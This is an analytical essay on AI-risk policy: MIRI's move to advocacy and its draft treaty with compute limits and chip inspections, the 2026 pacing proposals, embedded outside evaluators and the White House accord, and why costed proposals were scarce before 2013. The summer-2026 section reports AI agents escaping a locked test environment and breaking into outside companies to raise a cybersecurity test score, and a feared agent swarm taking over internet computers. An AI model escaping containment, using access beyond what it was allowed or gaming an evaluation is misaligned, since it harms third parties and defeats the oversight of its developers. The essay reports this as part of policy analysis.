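Early in 2024 MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, put policy and communications above research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, which is the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. It had also become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

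MIRI's turn to policy was, by its own account, its fourth main strategy since 2006, after building a community, the mathematical agenda of 2013, and a turn to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt was impossible to achieve. By 2024 MIRI was pursuing one because it rated the technical route's chances even lower, though it did not claim that politics had become easy.

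MIRI also took an unusual approach to politicians. It wrote in its communications strategy that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It noted that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, and feared that ordinary bargaining would weaken a law until it no longer worked. Kingdon treats this weakening as a normal part of softening up. If MIRI is right that a partial measure won't prevent a catastrophe, it can't settle for less, so it has to change what officials believe.

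MIRI's staff had little experience with this work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of MIRI's announcement admired the decision but wondered how people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment would manage work that needs quite different skills.

### An agreement between rivals

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to the book's website, many people, including members of both houses of Congress, had asked which specific proposals would help. The site's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* states that its writers are not policy experts. They had little to say about modest laws that Congress could pass soon, and much more about ambitious ones that would address the central danger.

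This is some of the best direct evidence that a ready solution matters, because it shows that officials asked for one after an advocate had won their attention. However, the evidence comes from the advocates, who do not name the members or say what any of them did with the answer.

MIRI's technical governance team issued its full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

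The two leading countries do not trust each other, so much of the agreement concerns verification. Governments would track the specialised chips that AI needs. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor its use. A country trying to cheat would need thousands of these chips to train a leading model in reasonable time, and they are much easier to find than software.

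Limits on chips and training would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would produce what took 1.6 × 10^25 at the start. The agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. This ban is the most intrusive part of the agreement and the hardest to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a large facility.

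The agreement specifies who would act, what they would do and how others would check. Its main drawback is that people would have to wait for the benefits of more powerful AI, which nobody can reliably quantify. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out immediately, though new methods could weaken it. They also said the political will did not yet exist. They have since tried to make the plan better known. In May 2026 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condensed more than fifty pages into a short informal post, and in July Scher and colleagues published a conference version.

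### A speed limit and a distance limit

The agreement is closer to Bill Hibbard's 2003 plan than to anything the Singularity Institute wrote at the time. Both the agreement and Hibbard's plan rely on treaties, inspectors and control of chips. However, Hibbard's limit was on computing speed, while today's best-known legal thresholds are based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

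California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many.

| | What it limits | Time to reach the limit at 10^15 operations per second | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's rule, 2003 | Speed of a learning machine: 10^15 operations per second | At the limit from the first second | The machine needs inspection and must value human happiness |
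| EU AI Act, 2024 | Total training: 10^25 operations | About 320 years | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| SB 53, 2025 | Total training: 10^26 operations | About 3,200 years | The developer must report critical safety incidents, and a large one must publish its safety plans |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Total training: 10^24 operations | About 32 years | Members ban the training |

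A single modern chip can exceed Hibbard's limit, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 performs roughly 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, more than twice his limit for an uninspected machine. On the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for weather models, it performs about 4 × 10^13, which matches the speed of the entire computing facility that Hibbard identified in 2003 as a likely place for machine intelligence to first appear.

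A company running 100,000 of these chips at 40% of their 16-bit speed would pass California's threshold in about 13 days. A government that still enforced Hibbard's number would inspect anyone who trained a model on one chip.

Inspectors can apply a limit on speed to hardware before anyone switches it on, but developers can easily evade it by using a slower machine for longer. A limit on total training computation prevents this, but inspectors must monitor the training run or trust the developer's records. MIRI's draft uses both kinds of limit. Its cluster limit is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, only 16 times Hibbard's figure, although computers have become enormously faster since he chose it. MIRI's founder had argued against Hibbard's rule in 2003, but by 2025 its staff wanted inspections for machines of a similar size.

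The laws in force are much milder. Neither the EU nor California limits the size of model that anyone may train or requires models to have particular values. Both require developers to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong, and both can fine those who don't. SB 53 closely resembles the reporting law that Yudkowsky mentioned in passing in 2008. A legislature was able to pass a law of the kind he described, though the resemblance doesn't show that anyone in Sacramento had read him.

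### The summer of 2026

An opportunity for policy proposals arose on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The agents had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

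A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Collecting 1,200 signatures in a week is hard, so the organisers had probably begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

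The letter is a policy proposal because it asks a government to act, but the action is to find out how a slowdown could work. The request names no agency, sum or date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended this kind of preparation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argued that if companies and governments don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. His argument applies Kingdon's reasoning to a window that might open later than the one in July.

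Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and now ran Anthropic, made a more definite proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a disobedient swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

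He proposed three steps:

- each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as an employee has;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

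Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic had recommended compulsory outside evaluation in an earlier framework for legislation, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. The proposal therefore needed no new science or organisation when the opportunity arose. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have six months to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop them from seeking out a lenient one.

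On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of it.

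The accord resembles Amodei's first step but promises less. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it includes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. It sets no limit on how fast they may advance. Softening up does roughly this to a proposal over years, but here the change took a few weeks.

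### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could remove narrowly defined details, and METR could publicly object to a removal. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

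METR's first large test of the arrangement came on 5 November, when it reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table showed readers how much was missing, which is more than a company's own report would normally tell them, but they still had to take METR's judgement on trust.

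Later that month, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In what he called an early outline, he suggested a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. He thought states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

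In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported much of the outline but doubted that it would constrain anyone who wanted to evade it. He could not see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use. He also thought the evaluators had received less access than promised. His doubt about risk reports resembles Yudkowsky's verification argument of 2001. Embedded evaluators reduce the problem because they can watch a company's daily work, but they cannot inspect evidence that the company withholds.

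### Which proposals were ready

Embedded evaluation came closest to a ready solution among the proposals of 2026. Anthropic would admit six outsiders to its offices, and readers could judge from their published reports whether the access was real. The direct cost was small for a company of its size. The greater concern was that trade secrets might leak, and the two sides negotiated over that. Anthropic carried out the plan within about five weeks of Amodei's essay because the first step needed nobody else's consent. In Yudkowsky's terms, it was a local strategy, though one aimed at oversight.

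MIRI's draft agreement was far more detailed, and it had been public for eight months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Neither the White House nor the companies adopted its limits. The draft is a useful case for Kingdon's model because it mostly meets the minimum standard for a ready solution but fails on cost and political support. Preparation let the evaluators get involved quickly, but it could not create support for a ban among the superpowers.

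It is also easy to overstate the role of preparation in the evaluators' case, because Amodei both proposed the step and ran the company that took it. Few policy entrepreneurs are in that position, and a small non-profit with an equally good plan might have waited much longer.

### Was it a mistake to build Friendly AI first?

The reversal at MIRI has led some early participants to ask whether its founders chose the wrong strategy. Wei Dai, whose warning about security proofs Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, reopened the question in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. The post quotes a 2004 suggestion to publicise the danger instead, which shows that at least one alternative was available at the time.

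Yudkowsky and Soares now argue against such a race on their website, If Anyone Builds It. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the site, says that nobody understands AI well enough to control a superintelligence, so it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build it first. The site adds that stopping might not be very hard. Yudkowsky has always thought that good intentions cannot make up for ignorance, but in 2001 he expected that a careful team would learn enough in time, and he has since given up that expectation.

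Defenders of the technical work distinguish hurrying to find a solution from hurrying to beat a rival, and say that people who share what they learn can hurry to find a solution without encouraging rivals. They also point out that even the best treaty imaginable only provides time, which somebody has to use to find out how to make AI safe. This is a good argument for having done the research but a weaker one for having neglected everything else, since the defenders accept that technical and political work both bring diminishing returns, and almost nobody was doing political work in 2004.

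Grace's essay lists the reasons that people in the field gave for not trying to slow AI down. Less careful developers might get there first if careful ones slowed down, worldwide coordination seemed hopeless, and criticism might cost safety researchers the goodwill they needed from friends in AI laboratories. She answered the first by saying that winning a race to build AI is not worthwhile if the AI kills the winner. She also noted that societies have held back valuable technologies before, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic research, without first getting every country to agree.

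Amodei thinks even the 2023 pause proposal made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models by studying the weak ones available then. He compared doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By that reasoning, a pause in 2004 would also have been too early.

But his objection applies only to proposals whose value lies in giving researchers more time to study models. A register of the largest computers, a public grant for safety research, or the publicity suggested in 2004 would not have depended on how capable the models were. Officials might have ignored all of these for years, but Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs expect that and keep revising their proposals in the meantime.

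## Did the lack of proposals slow uptake before 2013?

Before 2013, AI risk had few donors, few researchers and almost no attention from governments. Its advocates had also offered very few plans that any of these groups could act on. The lack of plans may help explain the lack of support, since Kingdon thought officials avoid problems that nobody can solve. But plenty of causes fail even with good plans, so this explanation needs a test that could prove it wrong.

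If a lack of proposals slowed uptake of AI risk, someone with money or authority should have asked what to do, got no usable answer and lost interest. Uptake should have risen once proposals appeared, and because of them rather than some other change at the time. Similar causes that had proposals should also have gained support faster. Evidence that the audience never believed in the danger would count against this explanation, since people don't ask for a plan to avert something they don't expect to happen.

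### A donor who asked

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell did ask the Singularity Institute about its plans. It told him in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for using more funding, and in 2012 he explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. The lack of a plan may have put him off, but missing plans play only a small part in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his long 2016 account of how he came round.

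Karnofsky had met the institute's supporters in 2007 and accepted much of their case, including that a powerful AI would not automatically share human values. He held back mainly because nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He assumed that a subject this important would have experts, and that if they stayed silent, they probably knew a strong objection and hadn't bothered to state it. By 2012 his best guess was that the objection was his own distinction between tools and agents.

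In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular objection to the institute's ideas, but were uninterested or feared looking unserious if they discussed such things. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced Karnofsky that he had been wrong about the hidden objection.

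| Cause | Why he held back | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of the messengers | No experts endorsed the institute, and many people he spoke to found its views silly | *Superintelligence* had a good reception, and the conference revealed no strong hidden objection |
| The argument itself | He thought people could build tools instead of agents | He saw no AI researcher use that argument against Bostrom |
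| Progress in AI | He expected people to be able to see how a program reached its answers | Deep learning made that look very hard, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) made agents look easier to build than tools |
| The institute's competence | Its staff seemed to think they might build advanced AI well before anyone else | The institute became better run and more focused |
| His own outlook | He distrusted projects that could not learn from frequent results | The history of philanthropy and science showed him that some such projects succeed |
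| Proposals | The institute's plans seemed unrealistic, its supporters resisted measurable tests, and he did not know whether any useful action against extinction remained untried | In 2015 he studied a call for proposals and decided to help fund it |

Karnofsky already believed that the risk was real by early 2015, before the call for proposals, and within months the call gave him something to fund. If he had believed it in 2011, he would have found little to fund except the general budget of an institute he considered badly run. But he did not believe it then, and he would have distrusted the judgement of the people behind even a perfect budget.

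This is one donor's testimony, and he described some of the events nine years after they happened. People also overlook causes of their own decisions. However, Karnofsky's job was to find out what a charity would do with more money, so he was less likely than most donors to forget that a plan had been missing.

Other donors gave without waiting for a plan. According to Timelines, Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 five years later. Several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

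The institute did publish a series of priced proposals in June 2012, which allows a partial test of the effect of prices. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that total spending in 2014 was still only $1.75 million, almost all of it at the renamed institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety. The steep growth therefore began two and a half years after the priced proposals, and after the book, the conference and Elon Musk's gift.

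### The panel at Asilomar

AI researchers looked into the long-term future of AI themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a panel on the subject as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

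AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* reproduces the panel's instructions, which were to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain autonomous systems. So a group of leading researchers had remedies on its agenda in 2008, five years before the institute turned to academic mathematics.

One subgroup considered the pace of AI and whether people might lose control of it. Another dealt with nearer problems, such as privacy and criminals who might use AI to write cleverer computer viruses. The third considered ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage. After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The chairs chose it partly as a symbol, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a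 way of altering genetic material.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, so that technical work could show how likely each was.

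The chairs gave the panel's conclusions more fully than its reasons. They traced the extreme forecasts to futurists, novelists and film-makers, and noted that AI had progressed gradually, at a pace AI scientists themselves found rather disappointing. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, faced a powerful new technique and had recently paused some of their own experiments. Slow progress is a fair reason to think a danger is distant, but it doesn't show that people could control a much more intelligent machine if someone built one. The chairs had promised a final report, but a 2012 book on the singularity still included the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012).

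A draft law from the institute would have had no effect on this audience, which doubted the problem itself, but a precise research problem might have had more. Someone could have answered the request for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" by writing one, and anyone with a suitable project could have responded to the interest in verification. But neither of the institute's main technical works at the time, *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave a computer scientist a small, well-defined task.

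Even so, those works reached some researchers. The third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared in December 2009, and Timelines notes that it was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. From late 2012 the institute's problems in logic also attracted a few mathematicians, soon after the institute offered the problems and before Bostrom's book came out.

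### What changed the researchers' minds

In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. About five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman thought the main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. Robots had been able to plan and search for years, but could hardly see or hear. Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove practically blind. Once programs could recognise what was around them, researchers could connect all the older methods to the real world.

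Selman added that these researchers still did not agree on what anyone should do. Their concern had grown before they agreed on remedies, which counts against the idea that missing remedies had held it back. He thought the field could agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because some of it, such as face recognition, already existed. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, partly because this offered researchers interesting work.

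The AAAI panel also led to a hundred-year programme of studies, which Horvitz proposed to Stanford University early in 2014 and Stanford accepted that June. A new group of experts would report every five years on how AI was affecting people. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed 18 topics, including loss of control. Horvitz still expected delays in putting AI to good use to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. The programme nevertheless committed researchers' time to the question, and Horvitz traced it to the AAAI panel, not to any request from the Singularity Institute.

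### The rival causes

The success of deep learning best fits the timing of researchers' interest. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began to hire and invest. Selman's change of mood followed within about two years. Deep learning explains less about donors, since Thiel and Tallinn gave before it succeeded and Karnofsky treated it as a secondary reason.

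The reception of *Superintelligence* suggests that missing proposals were not the main obstacle. The book was a work of philosophy that made nearly the same argument as the institute, with no budget or draft law, yet Karnofsky called its reception his most dramatic reason to reconsider. The comparison isn't clean, because Bostrom wrote more clearly than the institute had, held a post at Oxford, and published after deep learning had already made some researchers uneasy, though none of these differences involved a proposal.

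Donors and researchers both cared about the standing of the people warning about AI risk. Karnofsky wanted endorsements from experts, and the AAAI panel associated the warnings with novelists and futurists. Musk said he gave $10 million because leading AI researchers had called safety important. They had different interests in the subject and probably would not all have mentioned who was giving the warnings if it had made no difference.

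New donors are only a partial explanation. Musk and Open Philanthropy brought far more money than the field had ever had, which can help explain why more researchers started work after 2015. But their gifts can't explain why donors became interested, because someone had to persuade the donors before they gave.

### Too poor to plan

The lack of proposals may also have resulted from low funding, since someone has to be paid to write a careful plan. In 2011 the institute had a full-time staff of four. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, almost 300 teams sent in proposals within a few weeks. Many of those people could have written a similar proposal in 2010, but no one had offered to pay for the work.

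However, lack of money mainly explains the absence of thoroughly costed plans. A short plan setting out who should do what, and for how much, takes one person a few days. Bill Hibbard wrote a regulatory plan in three days in 2003, alone and without a grant. Luke Muehlhauser began publishing prices within a month of Karnofsky's critique, with much the same staff as before. The institute could afford an annual conference and a fellows programme, so it could have afforded a short plan. It wrote no policy proposals because Yudkowsky thought they would do harm, or that they would take up decades better spent on theory.

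### Telescopes with a price

Astronomers who worried about asteroids had a costed plan of the sort that AI risk lacked. Eugene Shoemaker held a workshop on the danger in 1981. Two other astronomers, Clark Chapman and David Morrison, published a popular book on it in 1989, and Morrison briefed members of Congress. Congress then asked NASA for a study, so the costed plan came after official interest had begun. This is the order we would expect if attention and money produce plans.

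NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (January 1992) proposed six new telescopes at $8 million each: $6 million for the telescope and its building, $1 million for light detectors and $1 million for computers. With a coordinating centre, the equipment would cost $50 million. The study estimated yearly running costs at $8 to $10 million in one place and $10 to $15 million in another. The United States would pay less than half, and the study listed NASA's share year by year, totalling $47 million from 1993 to 2000. In 25 years the telescopes would find 91% of the potentially dangerous asteroids more than a kilometre across. The study left aside the question of deflecting asteroids, which it expected to cost far more.

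That plan sets out who acts, what they do, what it costs and how to check whether it succeeded. But Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that NASA filed it and did little. In July 1994 the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving marks as large as the Earth. Congress asked for another plan, and a committee under Shoemaker delivered a cheaper one in 1995. NASA adopted the goal three years later.

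| | 1992 plan | 1995 plan | What NASA adopted in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes | Six new ones, 2.5 metres across | Two new ones, 2 metres across, and some existing smaller ones | Upgrades to existing ones |
| Cost | $50 million, then $8 to $15 million a year | $24 million over five years, then about $3.5 million a year | At least $3 million a year |
| Target for asteroids over 1 km | 91% in 25 years | 90% in 15 years, or 10 with outside help | 90% in 10 years |

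By the time of the decisive House hearing on 21 May 1998, there had been a false alarm about a possible asteroid strike in 2028, and the comet film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman complained that NASA could find $50 million to send people pictures of the Earth but not a few million for the search. Congressman Hall of Texas called the hearing a waste of time unless it led to action, and asked how much money was needed. He and the chairman told each witness to write a two-page action plan, although NASA already had two long plans.

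The preparation did affect the outcome. NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of the large asteroids in ten years, almost unchanged from the 1995 plan. It reached that goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* by Landis, Johnson and Fast. But a goal achieves much less without money. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020, but the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that neither the administration nor Congress had provided new funding, and that NASA had made little progress.

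The asteroid campaign had advantages that AI risk lacked. In 1998, astronomers knew of about 245 of the 2,000 large near-Earth asteroids they estimated existed, and they could calculate whether each one they found would hit the Earth. They had already discovered some of them using telescopes with electronic detectors. NASA had a budget and employed people who wanted to do the work, and the search threatened no company's business. Chapman could tell Congress that an American's chance of dying in an impact was about 1 in 20,000, the same as for a passenger plane crash. In 2003, nobody could count dangerous AIs or test for one, no agency was responsible for them, and any estimate of the danger was a guess.

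Each of these differences made the asteroid campaign easier, yet it still took six years and the appearance of a comet to get from a costed plan to a funded goal. If Congress had received an equally good plan for AI in 2003, it could easily have taken no action on it until 2013. One comparison can't establish how quickly such plans are usually adopted, but this one gives little reason to expect a proposal alone would have brought quick action on AI.

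### Would an early law have done harm?

Some advocates would say that they were right to propose nothing, because an early law would have locked in bad rules or discredited the subject. Hibbard's 2003 rule supports the worry about bad rules, since its happiness requirement was flawed and computers soon exceeded its threshold. Yudkowsky had also feared rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In 2009 the AAAI panel reviewed research on controlling the behaviour of machines, which Horvitz and Selman compared to those laws. But the panel also wanted better ways to verify what a system would do, which is a more useful aim than an unbreakable rule.

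But a bad law does harm only while it restricts somebody, and Hibbard's would have restricted very little for the first few years. Legislators could have corrected it in that time or forgotten about it, as often happens with numbers in statutes.

The worry about discrediting the subject is more serious. Researchers already considered the warnings alarmist, and even in 2014 Horvitz worried that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. If the institute had asked Congress in 2009 to license AI laboratories, members of the AAAI panel would probably have opposed it in public. Karnofsky would then have found experts opposing the institute when he looked for ones who endorsed it.

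Neither objection applies to a research grant. The AAAI panel wanted more work on verification, and a request for public money for it would have pleased the same researchers whom a licensing scheme would have angered. The false alarm of March 1998 also suggests that a cause can survive some embarrassment. Astronomers withdrew the warning within a day, and NASA still committed to the search ten weeks later. However, the institute lacked the reputation that astronomers could draw on.

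### How much it mattered

The lack of fundable proposals probably delayed some money from cautious donors, but the institute's poor standing delayed more. This ranking has about a three in four chance of being right, and it depends heavily on Karnofsky's account, since he was the only large donor who explained his reasons in such detail. With a good list of projects in 2011, the institute might have won a few small grants of about $20,000 each, the amount it later paid for a single paper, but it would not have won GiveWell's recommendation.

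The lack of policy proposals almost certainly made no difference to AI researchers before 2013, because most of those who considered the danger did not believe in it. However, there is perhaps a 60% chance that a few well-defined research problems in 2009 would have brought in a modest number of researchers several years earlier. The best evidence for this is the mathematicians who joined from 2012 onward. Researchers would not have entered the subject in large numbers until AI worked.

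The judgement about governments is the least certain, because hardly anyone tried to persuade them. Hibbard and Northwestern's John McGinnis each published a proposal that led to no official action, but nobody campaigned for either. Even a good plan would have had less than a one in ten chance of producing a major law or treaty on AI before 2013. A small step, such as a few million dollars for research or a study devoted to advanced AI, was more likely. Congress had already put a line about superhuman AI into a 2003 law without any lobbying from the institute. If someone had kept asking for ten years, the chance of such a step might have been one in four.

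The lack of proposals may have mattered more after 2013. The Obama administration was trying to understand AI safety by 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, but Allan Dafoe did not draft his list of open questions about governing AI until 2017.
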